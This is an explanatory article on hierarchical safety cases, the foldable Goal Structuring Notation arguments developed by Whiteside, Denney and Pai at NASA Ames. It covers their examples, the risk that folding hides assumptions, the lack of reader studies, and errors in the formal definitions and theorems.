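# Hierarchical safety cases: the work of Iain Whiteside, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai

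## What is a hierarchical safety case, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A hierarchical safety case, or hicase, is a safety argument drawn as a diagram whose parts can be folded into single boxes and opened again. Iain Whiteside, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai developed the idea between 2012 and 2015, starting at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They wanted to help engineers and regulators find their way around very large safety arguments. They also defined the folding mathematically, because they intended software to do it and wanted assurance that the software would leave the argument intact.

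A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It can show safety only for that use and environment. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) takes most of its examples from the Swift, an unmanned aircraft then under development at NASA Ames. The Swift's case justifies safety only in appropriate weather and within a defined range of operation.

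Regulators in several industries expect a safety case before they certify a system. Denney and Whiteside list nuclear power, defence, oil and gas, and rail. In a later journal article, *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai add aviation, medical devices and road vehicles, though they note that car makers, unlike aircraft makers, qualify their own vehicles against a standard rather than going through certification. Some guidelines do not require an explicit argument. Among those that do, some require a diagram and others leave it optional.

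A safety case also changes as the system does. Denney and Pai describe a preliminary case at the concept stage, followed by cases for design, implementation and operation, each self-contained but related to the rest. Before the system goes into service, regulators or independent auditors may have to read the case and decide whether they believe it.

### The Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers can write the argument in prose, but many draw it in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. GSN has six types of node and two types of arrow. Denney and Pai show all of them in a small argument about a lithium polymer battery system.

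The top node is a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, and it reads "Failures of LiPo battery system are acceptably tolerated". A context node beside it refers to the failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering study of the ways the battery can fail and the effects of each. Two strategies sit below the goal. The first is to argue over the identified failure modes, and a justification node gives the reason, which is that the failure modes characterise the set of failures. The second is to argue from redundancy, since there is a spare battery, on the assumption that the spare fails independently of the primary system. The failure-mode strategy leads to two smaller goals, that the design eliminates short circuits and that it acceptably mitigates thermal runaway (overheating that feeds on itself). An evidence node, the short circuit analysis, supports the short-circuit goal. The thermal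 runaway goal and the redundancy strategy still lack support, and a small diamond marks each as unfinished.

The "is supported by" arrow runs from a goal to its strategies, from a strategy to its smaller goals, and from a goal to its evidence. The "in context of" arrow connects context, assumption and justification nodes to the nodes they qualify. Goals are drawn as rectangles, strategies as parallelograms and evidence as circles. A node usually holds a short label and a link to a longer document, so the full safety case consists of the diagram and the linked documents.

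### How large the arguments get

The battery argument has nine nodes and can be taken in at a glance, but real safety cases are much longer. Denney and Whiteside estimate that a typical safety case for a medium-size North Sea production platform is 490 to 660 pages long, a figure they call anecdotal. *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Whiteside, 2015) cites a safety case for tracking aircraft on airport surfaces whose preliminary version was about 200 pages long, with the interim and operational versions still to come.

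Page counts exaggerate the size of the argument itself. As Denney and Pai point out, authors typically construct an argument only for the key parts of a case, and the rest is supporting material such as the hazard analysis. Their node counts are a better measure. One end-to-end slice of the Swift's safety case, including claims about software, contains over 500 elements. Colleagues at Ames generated an argument of well over 2,000 nodes for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft, to bring together more than 500 requirements.

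A safety case can be this large and still be poor. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review, recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that the aircraft's safety case, outsourced in 2004–05, had produced a large amount of paper and missed obvious risks. A better diagram could at most have made the gaps easier for a reviewer to spot, because folding an argument does not reveal hazards that its writers overlooked.

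Complaints about the size of safety cases also predate the work at NASA. *Safety Case Development*, an earlier paper based on experience in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, warned that the volume of low-level analysis could obscure the high-level argument. Safety cases at that time were normally single linear documents. Diagrams were meant to help, but they also grew large.

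### Generated arguments and lost structure

Part of the growth came from automation. By 2012 Denney, Pai and their colleagues were using software to generate pieces of safety argument from tables of hazards and requirements, and from the output of theorem provers, which are programs that construct or check mathematical proofs. A small table can produce a much larger argument. In Denney and Pai's example from the Swift, an excerpt of a hazard table with four hazards becomes an argument of 11 goals and eight strategies, and none of its branches reaches evidence yet. Four of the five branches end in safety requirements, each of which still needs its own argument. The fifth ends in a claim about a switch that sticks open, for which the excerpt lists no mitigation or requirement.

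Formal proofs produce even more detail. AutoCert, a tool that the Ames group used to verify the Swift's autopilot code, breaks a claim about the code into verification conditions, logical statements that a theorem prover can settle one by one. For each condition, the generated argument contains five nodes: a goal that the condition holds, a strategy of proving it automatically, a context node with the name and version of the prover, a further goal that a proof establishes the condition, and an evidence node for the proof. An engineer writing the argument by hand would probably have covered all of this in a sentence.

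The repetition also gives generated fragments a regular structure, which Denney and Whiteside argued a tool could and should use to help people understand the result. A flat argument, meaning an ordinary GSN argument with nothing folded, gives no way to do this.

The structure of a hand-written argument also becomes hard to see, for a related reason. The Swift's argument follows a simple plan, dividing first by subsystem (ground station, aircraft, communications) and then by phase of operation, from taxi and take-off to landing. But GSN uses the same parallelogram for the division into subsystems and for a step near the bottom that calls a theorem prover, so the diagram does not distinguish major steps from details. As engineers refine the claims, they add more nodes between one major step and the next. Denney and Whiteside remark that the structure is clear to the author, "if only at the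 time of writing".

A reader who starts from the bottom, with a claim about one formula in the autopilot, may be unable to tell what it has to do with the safety of the aircraft, because a long chain of intermediate goals connects the two. Denney and Pai observe that different people, such as software engineers and safety engineers, may write different parts of the argument at different times. This adds to the difficulty, because there may be no single author who ever had the whole plan in mind.

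### The proposal

To address this, Denney and Whiteside let the author draw a box around a fragment of the argument and give the box a name. They called such a box a hierarchical node, or hinode, and it can contain other hinodes. The reader can open a hinode to see the fragment inside, or close it to see a single node that behaves as a goal, a strategy or an evidence node, depending on what it encloses.

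The battery argument is too small to need hierarchy, but it shows how hierarchy works. Suppose an engineer draws a box around the failure-mode strategy, its justification, the short-circuit goal and the short-circuit analysis, leaving the thermal runaway goal outside. When the box is closed, it acts as a strategy, with the top-level goal above it and the thermal runaway goal below. One node now stands in for four, which makes the unfinished thermal runaway goal easier to notice. The short-circuit material is still in the file, and anyone who doubts it can open the box and check.

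### From proofs to safety cases

The boxes came from work on mathematical proof. People who use an interactive theorem prover usually call tactics, commands that can each carry out a series of steps, rather than apply the rules of logic one at a time. One tactic can call others, so a finished proof has a natural nesting, which the usual drawing of a proof as a tree of single steps leaves out. Denney, Power and Tourlas (2006) show this nesting in their hierarchical proof trees, or hiproofs, by drawing each node as a rectangle instead of a point, so that one node can sit inside another.

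*Hiproofs*, an early manuscript by Denney, Power and Tourlas, includes a short proof that A implies both A and x = x. Working backwards from this statement, the prover first applies a rule that takes A as a hypothesis, then a rule that splits "both A and x = x" into two subgoals. An axiom proves A, and the reflexivity of equality proves x = x. The first two steps use introduction rules. Many provers have a tactic with a name like Intros that applies every such rule it can, so a box labelled Intros goes around those steps. A more powerful tactic, Prop, calls Intros and then tries axioms, and its box encloses the Intros box. Removing all the boxes leaves the ordinary proof, called the hiproof's skeleton, which is the same however the proof is boxed.

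Denney and Whiteside apply this to safety arguments by analogy. A strategy in GSN corresponds to a tactic or a rule of inference, since each turns a goal into simpler goals. An evidence node corresponds to an axiom, since each settles a goal without introducing others. Context, assumptions and justifications become attributes of the goals and strategies they belong to. A box around several strategies then corresponds to Intros.

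They admit that the analogy with proofs is incomplete. A goal in a safety case can have several strategies that support it independently, for extra assurance, as the battery goal does with its failure modes and its spare, whereas a proof needs only one valid derivation. Hiproofs also label their nodes only with tactics and leave the goals implicit in the connections. GSN draws goals, strategies and evidence as separate nodes, so a hicase needs extra rules about which type of node a box may stand for. Hicases also lack the guarantee that a theorem prover gives by checking each step of a proof, because no formal system checks that a GSN strategy really supports the goal above it.

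### Whiteside, Denney and Pai

Denney did most of the work on hiproofs while in Edinburgh, and Whiteside later took a doctorate there. Hiproofs were close to Whiteside's doctoral work, though apparently not its main subject, and the exact connection is not entirely clear. *Proof Engineering*, a University of Edinburgh web page by the computer scientist David Aspinall, gives the subject of Whiteside's thesis, completed in 2013, as refactoring proofs, which means reorganising proof scripts without changing what they prove. The page lists Aspinall's own work on hiproofs with Denney and Christoph Lüth separately. But *A Hiproof Interface for Viewing and Constructing Proofs*, a set of slides from August 2009, outlines a plan for a hiproof viewer and ends with a note that the project is connected to Whiteside's PhD.

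Whiteside did the first work on hicases as an intern at Ames, with money from NASA's Aviation Safety Program. Denney, who was also at Ames by then, co-wrote the resulting memorandum. Pai joined them for the 2013 and 2015 papers. He had already worked with Denney on the Swift's safety case and on AdvoCATE, the assurance case tool in which the group implemented hicases. By the time of the last paper, Whiteside had moved to Newcastle University.

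### Stone's frigate

Denney and Whiteside cite one earlier attempt at hierarchy in a safety case. *On Arguing the Safety of Large Systems* (Stone, 2005) covers the upgrade of a Royal Australian Navy frigate from a class that had first entered service more than 35 years before. The navy's regulations required evidence of safety for new acquisitions, preferably a safety case if the system was major. Denney and Whiteside, who date the paper to 2006, say that Stone built the case in a spreadsheet, broke the argument down by subsystem, hazard and so on, and used indentation to show the hierarchy.

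In their terms, Stone's method could express only hierarchical evidence, a box that contains a branch of the argument down to its supporting evidence. It could not express a hierarchical strategy, which hides a middle section of the argument and leaves the goals below it in view. An indented list has the same limitation, because collapsing a line hides everything beneath it. A reader cannot hide three intermediate steps and still see the fourth. Hiding the middle of an argument is therefore the clearest advance on Stone. The 2015 paper describes AdvoCATE's version as, to its authors' knowledge, the first implementation of hierarchy for safety cases, which is true only if the spreadsheet is not considered an implementation.

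### The three publications

Denney and Whiteside originally proposed hierarchical safety cases in a NASA memorandum of December 2012. They work through examples from the Swift, give two formal definitions (one of them closer to the software) and describe a prototype in AdvoCATE. The reference list of the 2015 paper dates the memorandum to 2011, but the memorandum's cover and report number both have 2012.

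In 2013 Whiteside, Denney and Pai published a six-page paper, also titled *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium. It introduced hicases to formal methods researchers, briefly set out their foundations and related them to other safety case concepts.

The 2015 paper is mostly mathematics. Denney and colleagues had found that the formal specification of AdvoCATE's operations had not kept up with the code, which left a gap in the assurance of any argument built with the tool. They tightened the definition of a hicase, stated exactly which fragments an author may enclose in a box, and added proofs that boxing a fragment leaves the underlying argument unchanged. They also replaced the Swift example with one from another real safety case, for a ground-based system that helps unmanned aircraft detect and avoid other air traffic.

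## What does hierarchy add for people who read and review large arguments?

Hierarchy changes how much of a safety argument a reader sees at once, without changing its claims or evidence. Of the three kinds of hinode, hierarchical evidence hides a finished sub-argument, a hierarchical goal hides a chain of claims, and a hierarchical strategy hides either a run of related steps or side branches that the author considers minor.

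### The three kinds of hinode

Hierarchical evidence is the simplest kind of hierarchical node. In the generated part of the Swift's argument, each verification condition came with the same few nodes recording how a theorem prover had settled it. Denney and Whiteside drew a box, H1, around everything below the claim that the condition holds. When H1 is closed, it appears as a single evidence node. The autopilot code has many verification conditions, so the same box can appear many times, and larger boxes further up the proof can enclose groups of these.

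This partly undoes a problem that the group's own tools had created. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon's 2015 survey of proposals to make safety arguments more formal, quotes a 2009 admission by Basir, Denney and Fischer that proofs converted directly into safety cases "typically contain too many details". Engineers who verify software formally usually just cite the proof as evidence, and Denney and Pai note that a closed hinode has the same structure and meaning as such a citation. But a sceptical reader can open a hinode and see what the prover did, which a plain citation doesn't allow.

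Authors can use a hierarchical strategy to group steps that belong to one idea. In the middle of the Swift's argument, two strategies support the claim that the software works correctly during descent. Denney and Whiteside put them in one box and labelled it "Correctness argument over architectural breakdown", so a reader can see what the two strategies are for.

They also use hierarchical strategies to hide side branches. The argument for the autopilot's design includes two goals that the developer thought unimportant: that a software object is properly initialised, and that the current, previous and next waypoints are properly defined. A box hides both goals and their support, leaving visible the goal that the specification for computing the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is correct. Denney and Whiteside take the deep tree of argument below this goal as some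 evidence that it matters more than the other two. This is weak evidence, because a claim can be easy to support and still be critical to safety. Readers of the closed version rely on the developer's opinion about what is minor.

The aileron proof is a larger example. AutoCert had produced a proof that the autopilot correctly computes the command for the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. Denney and Whiteside call the original proof "very detailed and unreadable for humans". The calculation is much easier to follow than the proof. The autopilot works out a desired heading, then a desired roll, then the aileron command.

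The proof starts from the claim that the aileron command is correct. At this step, a hierarchical strategy, H16, hides the trivial side conditions and leaves a single goal, that the desired roll is correct. The argument then moves on to the desired heading, so the folded proof follows the calculation in reverse. Denney and Whiteside say this makes the correctness of the sequence clearer to "an expert familiar with the system". They do not report asking any such experts, and someone who does not know how an autopilot steers would probably find it less helpful.

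They also tried hierarchy on the Swift's whole safety argument. One large box describes the overall approach, and inside it each subsystem's safety argument has its own hierarchical evidence node. A reader can see the division into subsystems without following any one argument down to the code.

Hierarchical goals were less common in the real safety cases that Denney and Whiteside studied. In their example, an argument generated from hazard and requirements tables, they used hierarchical goals to group the functional requirements. In the 2015 example, however, hierarchical goals account for much of the reduction in diagram size.

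### The traffic-avoidance argument

In that example, unmanned aircraft cross a corridor of airspace while a ground radar scans for other traffic. The top goal, G7, is that the system acceptably avoids intruder aircraft in the corridor. One strategy divides this into a claim about procedures (G8) and a claim about technical implementation (G9). The flat argument has 45 nodes.

Denney and colleagues enclose G8 and everything below it in a hierarchical goal, HG2. Inside HG2, one line of argument covers procedures that the aircraft's operators carry out, and another covers coordination with air traffic control and other airspace users. The hierarchical strategy HS1 encloses six nodes in the upper part of the first line, where the argument introduces the operators' procedures and divides them into spatial and temporal ones. Two goals stay visible below HS1: the procedures constrain flight patterns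 and airspeed (G11), and they restrict flights to specific operational windows (G15).

HE2 is a hierarchical evidence node that encloses all the support for G15. It contains a strategy, two goals about entering and leaving the corridor, and three items from the operating procedures. One goal is that an aircraft may enter only when the radar has detected no intruders.

HS3 is built much like HE2. It contains a strategy, three goals about informing other traffic, and three pieces of evidence, including official notices and warnings on nearby airports' information services. But the engineers had marked the strategy as incomplete, so HS3 is a hierarchical strategy and not hierarchical evidence. A reader who knows the convention can tell from the closed boxes that HE2 is finished and HS3 is not. "Finished" means only that every branch reaches evidence, even if that evidence is poor.

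Denney and colleagues print a version of the diagram with most of the smaller boxes closed, which shows 18 of the original 45 nodes. Closing HG2 and the matching box around the technical half, HG1, leaves six nodes. Judging by the node text, these must be the top goal, its strategy, two context nodes and the two boxes.

The reduction from 45 nodes to six measures how much is displayed, not how well readers understand it. The argument still depends just as much on the 41 original nodes that are now hidden. Putting a box around the entire argument would reduce the count to one without helping anyone. The six nodes do show that the case for safe avoidance rests on procedures and on technical measures, which is useful to a newcomer, but a reviewer needs to know much more.

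Readers depend more on a box's label when the box is closed. The claim in G8 is that the procedures are "acceptable for avoiding intruder aircraft", but the label on HG2 says that they assure avoidance, which is a stronger claim. Authors write these labels themselves, and the formal rules for hinodes cover node types and connections, not wording. A reader who never opens HG2 could come away believing more than the argument inside is meant to show.

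### Hinodes and modules

GSN already had modules for dividing up large arguments, and Denney and colleagues present hierarchy as a complement to them. For example, Denney and Pai divide the traffic-avoidance case into modules for detection requirements, avoidance requirements, hazards, the volume of airspace under threat, and phases of flight. The 45-node argument comes from the avoidance module, so the hinodes fold up an argument within a single module.

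When an argument in one module needs a claim that is supported in another, the author inserts an "away goal" that points to that claim. A hinode is instead an extra node around material already in the current argument, and deleting it puts the contents back where they were. A module can also hold several separate arguments, each with its own top claim, while a hinode always encloses one fragment with one root.

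Modules have informal contracts that they must fulfil. Hinodes have no equivalent, which reflects their different purpose. Engineers use modules to reuse arguments, divide work between teams and limit how far a change spreads. A hinode does not help much with these tasks because nobody has agreed what it must provide to the rest of the argument. Modules also tend to be large segments of a case, while Denney and Whiteside think hinodes are useful at every scale.

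For readers, the most important difference between hinodes and GSN modules is that a hinode can start with a strategy. HS1 starts with one and ends with two goals that remain visible. According to Denney and colleagues, no GSN module can correspond to a fragment like this. Modules, like Stone's spreadsheet, therefore cannot hide just the middle of an argument.

In 2012 Denney and Whiteside also pointed out that hinodes, unlike modules at the time, could be nested inside one another. This advantage matters less now that AdvoCATE lets users arrange modules in a hierarchy too.

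### Hidden assumptions

The most serious objection to folding is that closing a hinode hides the context, assumption and justification nodes, which AdvoCATE places inside it with the goals and strategies they qualify. Denney and Whiteside considered leaving these nodes outside and connecting them to the hinode, but decided this would make the diagram too cluttered. They suggested that later versions might offer it as an option.

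The traffic-avoidance argument has two assumption nodes. One is that the unmanned aircraft is airworthy, and the other is that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders. Neither can be among the six nodes left at the end. Losing the radar assumption is serious because the procedure for entering the corridor depends on it. If the radar misses an aircraft, the procedure allows entry anyway.

Hierarchical strategies raise a subtler problem because a goal in GSN inherits the assumptions and context of the nodes above it, and a closed strategy hides some of those nodes but still shows the goal. HS1, for example, appears to contain a context node that limits the avoidance procedures to "non-cooperative" general aviation traffic, meaning roughly light aircraft that do not transmit their position. When HS1 is closed, a reader sees the claim that restricting flights to certain windows acceptably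 avoids intruder aircraft, but not that it covers only this kind of traffic.

Denney and Whiteside acknowledge that they had "not carefully considered assumptions and contextual nodes". They say that checking assumptions for consistency is an important part of reviewing a safety case, but that inheritance makes this difficult and confusing in a large one. They suggest writing assumptions in a formal logic, with rules for how assumptions pass down the argument, but leave this for future work.

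AdvoCATE already does something similar for unfinished work. A hinode counts as undeveloped if anything inside it is undeveloped, so the warning carries over to the box. Neither the 2012 nor the 2015 paper describes an equivalent warning for assumptions. When a user searches an argument and views only the matching nodes, AdvoCATE can also show a placeholder with the number of nodes left out. But Denney and Pai say this number covers core nodes (goals, strategies and evidence), so a hidden assumption would not add to it.

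Other work on safety arguments gives reasons to keep context visible. In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) propose ways to write safety arguments without diagrams. They recommend stating context before each intermediate conclusion, so that the reader has it before judging whether the conclusion follows. A closed hinode instead shows the conclusion and leaves the reader to look for its conditions. Keeping the context nodes visible would not fully solve the problem, however. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon argues that definitions of GSN's context node allow several interpretations, and that confidence in a system's safety may be misplaced if readers interpret it differently.

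Denney and colleagues anticipate the worry that hierarchy could hide material from reviewers. They say that the safety case "must still be reviewed in its entirety" and that hierarchy lets reviewers view it abstractly or in detail as needed. This is a good answer if the regulator does read every hidden part, but such a reviewer has just as much to read as before and gains only a better sense of where each part belongs.

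The reply is less convincing for other readers. Denney and Whiteside recommend folding partly for "a cursory viewing", in which a reader concentrates on the important paths. Managers and engineers who read a safety case this way may never open the boxes, and would then miss the assumption about the radar.

### Evidence from readers

Neither the 2012 memorandum nor the 2015 paper reports a study with readers. The memorandum claims that hicases clarify the structure of a safety case and improve the quality of the argument, but supports this only with examples that its authors folded themselves. The 2015 paper says more cautiously that a hicase "may be, intuitively, easier to understand" than the flat version.

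Graydon surveyed 20 papers from across the field, including the 2013 paper on hicases, and likewise concluded that none gives substantial empirical evidence for the benefits of formalising arguments. This criticism is about formal methods more than folding. Graydon notes that the 2013 paper claims little for its formal syntax except that it made the display and editing tools possible.

There appears to be no controlled experiment on hicases, or on folded GSN diagrams of any kind. The nearest studies concern other notations, and their results are mixed:

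- Staron, Burden and Heldal gave software requirements to 87 students in Italy and Sweden. Students understood the requirements significantly better when the documents included diagrams, and took no longer over the task.
- Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in experiments with master's students, tables worked better than diagrams made of icons for understanding security risks.
- *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* tested a method of breaking an argument into standard parts, such as a claim and its grounds. Participants evaluated and communicated the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. The method helped with only one of them.
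- In *text vs graphs in argument analysis*, 20 people analysed political debates with a text editor and a graph editor. Each had advantages, and neither was better overall.

None of these studies examined diagrams with parts that readers can open and close. At most they suggest that a diagram's effect depends on the notation and the material, which is a reason not to assume that a smaller diagram is easier to understand.

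What hierarchy adds may also depend on the reader. Heavner and Holloway draw on research into learning from text, which found that readers with little background do better with a text that includes every step. Readers who know the subject can learn more from a text with gaps, because they have to work out the missing steps. If this carries over to diagrams, closed hinodes would suit experienced engineers and make things harder for newcomers. That would fit the aileron example, which Denney and Whiteside recommend for experts. This is an extrapolation, though, and an expert who fills a gap from memory might add something that isn't in the argument.

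Graydon proposes an experiment to measure reading speed and comprehension for formal arguments, with an informal version as the control and participants from the professions that read safety cases. The design could easily be adapted to hicases by having one group read the flat traffic-avoidance argument and another read the folded version. The questions would need to cover the assumptions as well as the main claims, since a group could grasp the outline faster but miss that the whole argument depends on the radar.

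## How is hierarchy defined mathematically, and what do the theorems guarantee?

Denney and colleagues model a safety argument as a tree, and a hinode as an extra node that contains other nodes. Their 2015 paper defines hierarchy with two relations between nodes, "connects to" and "is inside", and states five theorems about it. The most useful one for engineers is that drawing a box around part of an argument leaves the underlying flat argument unchanged. Several of the printed definitions contain errors, but every error described below has a short fix.

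### Flat arguments

A flat argument consists of a set of nodes, a label giving each node one of GSN's six types, and a connector relation, written →. One relation is enough for both kinds of GSN arrow, because the type of the node an arrow points to determines the arrow's kind.

The connectors must form a finite forest, which means one or more separate trees. There are therefore no loops, and no node has two parents. Four rules restrict the types:

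- Every root is a goal.
- Arrows leave only goals and strategies.
- A goal never connects directly to another goal.
- A strategy never connects directly to another strategy or to evidence.

Denney and Whiteside use a small tree in the 2012 memorandum to demonstrate their software, and it is enough to show how the definitions work:

```
G1 → S1
S1 → G2 → S2 → G4 → E2
S1 → G3 → E1
```

Strategy S1 divides the top goal, G1, into G2 and G3. Evidence E1 settles G3 directly, while strategy S2 reduces G2 to G4. The argument is fully developed because every goal leads to evidence.

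### Adding a box

The second relation, written <, means "is inside". It also forms a forest, so boxes can nest but cannot partly overlap.

Suppose an engineer wants to enclose S1, G2, G3, E1 and S2 in a hinode, h. In AdvoCATE, the engineer selects G1 and G4, the goals just outside h, and the tool determines what h contains. It then replaces the arrow G1→S1 with G1→h. The other arrows stay the same, including S2→G4, which now crosses the boundary of h.

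Five conditions link the two relations:

1. An arrow from outside a box cannot end inside it. This is why the arrow from G1 has to move to h.
2. Arrows start only from nodes with nothing inside them. The arrow to G4 therefore still comes from S2, and h has no outgoing arrow of its own.
3. A node inside a box cannot lead, by any chain of arrows, to the box itself.
4. Among the nodes at one level of a box, or at the top level, at most one has no incoming arrow. Each box therefore has a single entry point, which for h is S1.
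5. The type of a hinode depends on its entry point, on where its outgoing arrows go and, in some cases, on whether its contents are finished.

The first four conditions come from the work on hiproofs, and GSN's node types require the fifth. A box that starts with a strategy is a hierarchical strategy if its outgoing arrows all lead to goals. If it has no outgoing arrows, it is hierarchical evidence when fully developed and still a strategy when unfinished. A box that starts with a goal is a hierarchical goal, provided that any outgoing arrows lead to strategies or evidence.

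In the example, h starts with S1 and its only outgoing arrow leads to the goal G4, so h is a strategy. If the engineer had also enclosed G4 and E2, no arrow would have left the box and h would have been evidence.

### Skeletons and views

To recover the skeleton, one deletes every hinode and redirects each arrow that ended at a hinode to that hinode's entry point. If the entry point is itself a hinode, the arrow continues to the entry point of that hinode. In the example, h disappears and G1→h becomes G1→S1, which restores the original tree.

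A view is a flat argument obtained by choosing, for each hinode, either the node or its contents. Choosing h leaves G1, h, G4 and E2. S2 is hidden, so its arrow to G4 starts at h instead, and the closed view is G1→h→G4→E2. Choosing the contents of h gives the skeleton. AdvoCATE displays an open hinode as a box around its contents, while the formal view contains only the contents.

### The five theorems

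| Theorem | What it states | Proof in the 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual exclusivity | A hinode can meet the conditions for only one of the three types. | Omitted for lack of space |
| 2. Skeleton | Removing all the boxes from a hicase leaves a well-formed flat argument. | Omitted for lack of space |
| 3. Correctness of hierarchisation | Adding a box to a permitted fragment gives a well-formed hicase with the same skeleton. | Sketched |
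| 4. A skeleton is a view | Opening every box is one of the ways to view a hicase. | Short proof |
| 5. A view is a safety case | Any choice of open and closed boxes gives a well-formed flat argument. | Partly written out, with some cases left as similar |

Theorem 3 depends on which fragments an author may enclose. A fragment must be connected and have one root. It must include the context nodes attached to its members, and it cannot skip a node in the middle of a chain. If it starts with a strategy, each branch of the fragment must end at a strategy or at evidence. An author cannot put S1 and G2 in a box by themselves, because G2 is a goal. An unfinished goal at the bottom of a branch must also stay outside a strategy box, so readers can still see it.

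The main idea of the proof is that adding a box redirects at most one arrow, which then points to the new hinode instead of the old entry point. This cannot create a loop, since the hinode did not exist before. Taking the skeleton redirects the arrow back to the old entry point.

### Errors in the printed definitions

Testing the definitions on small trees reveals several errors. The diagnoses and repairs that follow come from these tests, not from a published correction. Denney and Pai restate the definition of a hicase in their journal article, but they omit the five linking conditions and refer readers to the 2015 paper for them.

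The printed condition for a strategy contains an error that affects Theorem 1. It requires that every outgoing arrow leads to a goal *or* that the contents are unfinished. A box around S2, G4 and E2, which is finished and has no outgoing arrows, should be evidence and meets the condition for evidence. But it also counts as a strategy, because the first half of the strategy condition is trivially true when there are no outgoing arrows.

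The same "or" also wrongly allows another kind of box. If E2 were missing, a box around S1 and G2 would count as a strategy because the argument below S1 is unfinished, even though one of the box's outgoing arrows leads to another strategy, S2. Closing the box would connect one strategy directly to another, contrary to Theorem 5. An author could not create this box under the rules for adding boxes, but the definition of a hicase allows it. Both problems disappear if every outgoing arrow must lead to a goal and the box must also have at least one outgoing arrow or something unfinished inside.

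A more worrying error is in the rule that assigns a type to a new box. Suppose S2 also leads to a goal G5, and an engineer encloses everything below G1 except G5. All the branches inside the box end in evidence. The printed rule then checks whether the root of the enclosed fragment, S1, has any children outside the box. S1 has none, so the rule labels the box as evidence. But the arrow from S2 to G5 leaves the box, so the box should be a strategy. The closed view would show an arrow leaving an evidence node, which the rules for flat arguments forbid. Checking every node in the fragment for arrows that leave the box would fix the rule.

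Denney and colleagues state that AdvoCATE uses this definition to create hinodes. If the software followed it literally, a reader could see an evidence node and assume the branch was finished even though G5 might have no support. The mistake may exist only in the printed version.

The definition of "fully developed" has a problem too. Denney and colleagues require every goal to lead to evidence, and say this is equivalent to every path leading to evidence. The two conditions differ when a goal has one finished strategy and one undeveloped one. In the battery argument, for example, engineers might supply evidence about thermal runaway but never develop the strategy of arguing from redundancy. Every goal would still lead to evidence, but the path through the redundancy strategy would end at that strategy.

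Denney and Pai use both readings. When they discuss searching an argument, they describe a fragment as completely developed if all its paths lead to evidence. But their completeness check on the Swift's argument requires only that each goal have some path to evidence, so the battery argument would pass with the redundancy strategy still empty.

The stricter reading works better for hierarchy. A box around a single empty strategy contains no goals, so on the weaker reading it is fully developed by default and counts as evidence. The traffic-avoidance diagram has such a box, around a strategy about airworthiness, and correctly shows it as a hierarchical strategy. Even the stricter reading doesn't explain HS3, another box in that diagram. Its branches appear to reach evidence, but the engineers marked its strategy as incomplete. The 2015 definitions treat such marks as separate attributes of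 nodes. To match the diagram, a node marked as incomplete would have to count as unfinished, whatever is below it.

The printed definition of a view needs correcting. A view must not contain both a box and something inside it, and it must not leave out part of the argument. To prevent omissions, the definition adds a node if there is *some* chosen node that it neither contains nor is inside. In the example, choosing G1 would force both h and S1 into the view, since neither contains G1 or is inside it. But S1 is inside h, so the view cannot contain both. The printed rule therefore excludes both the closed view and the skeleton. It should add only nodes that neither contain nor are inside *any* chosen node. The proof of Theorem 4 checks the arrows of the skeleton but not this condition on its nodes.

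The rules for arrows in a view also omit a case. Suppose a second box encloses G4 and E2, so S2 connects to that box. If a reader closes h and opens the second box, the view should show an arrow from h to G4. The printed rules cover a closed box at the start of an arrow and an open box at the end, but not both at once, so the view splits into two pieces, G1→h and G4→E2. Combining the two rules restores the missing arrow.

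The definition of a fragment does not fully prevent overlaps. With h in place, S2, G4 and E2 meet the printed conditions for a fragment, although S2 is inside h and the other two are outside. Enclosing them would pull G4 and E2 into h. Then h would be finished and have no outgoing arrows, but would still be labelled a strategy. Adding the condition that a fragment's outermost nodes all lie directly within the same box, or all lie at the top level, would prevent this.

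These errors don't undermine the basic idea of hierarchy, but the theorems need the corrected definitions. The 2015 paper alone is not enough to justify citing the five results as fully proved.

### What changed between 2012 and 2015

The 2012 memorandum has more serious errors, three of which the 2015 paper corrects. Denney and Whiteside intended their third linking condition to make arrows start from innermost nodes, but as printed it rules out every arrow. They also required every node without an incoming arrow to be a goal. This excludes hierarchical strategies such as h, because its entry point is the strategy S1, which has no incoming arrow once that arrow is moved to the box. The 2015 paper applies the requirement only to roots that are not inside any box.

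The third error is in the skeleton, where the 2012 rule connects G1 to every ordinary node inside h instead of only to S1. This rule resembles one in the hiproofs paper by Denney and colleagues. In that paper, the formula defines an ordering of the nodes, and one then derives a tree from that ordering. Denney and Whiteside used the formula to define the arrows themselves.

The 2012 and 2015 versions also differ in smaller ways. In 2012, a hinode counted as undeveloped only if it contained an undeveloped node of its own type, so an unfinished goal inside a hierarchical strategy would not have triggered the warning. The 2015 version counts a hinode as undeveloped if it contains any undeveloped node. The 2012 memorandum also leaves the formal definition of a view to future work.

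The memorandum's second definition of a hicase, which is closer to the software, records each hinode by one input goal and a set of output goals, which for h are G1 and G4. According to the abstract, the memorandum proves that its two definitions correspond, but a footnote near the end reads, "We believe them to be equivalent, but have not yet proved it." The footnote is more accurate, because the memorandum only outlines how to translate between the two definitions of a flat argument, and its second definition of a hicase does not cover hierarchical goals. The hiproofs paper has an equivalence theorem for its own two definitions, with translations that undo each other and preserve the skeleton.

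The 2015 paper drops the second definition and says that the implementation "closely matches" the remaining one, but it does not prove anything about the code. The theorems specify what AdvoCATE should do, and someone would still have to verify that it does.

### The limits of a theory of shape

The theorems apply only to arguments that follow the strict rules. Denney and Pai acknowledge that engineers often connect goals directly to other goals or use the same evidence in two places, and AdvoCATE allows both. The theorems don't cover an argument with shared evidence because it isn't a forest. They also don't cover every operation on a hicase. For example, AdvoCATE lets users delete a single box, but the 2015 paper defines only the removal of all the boxes at once.

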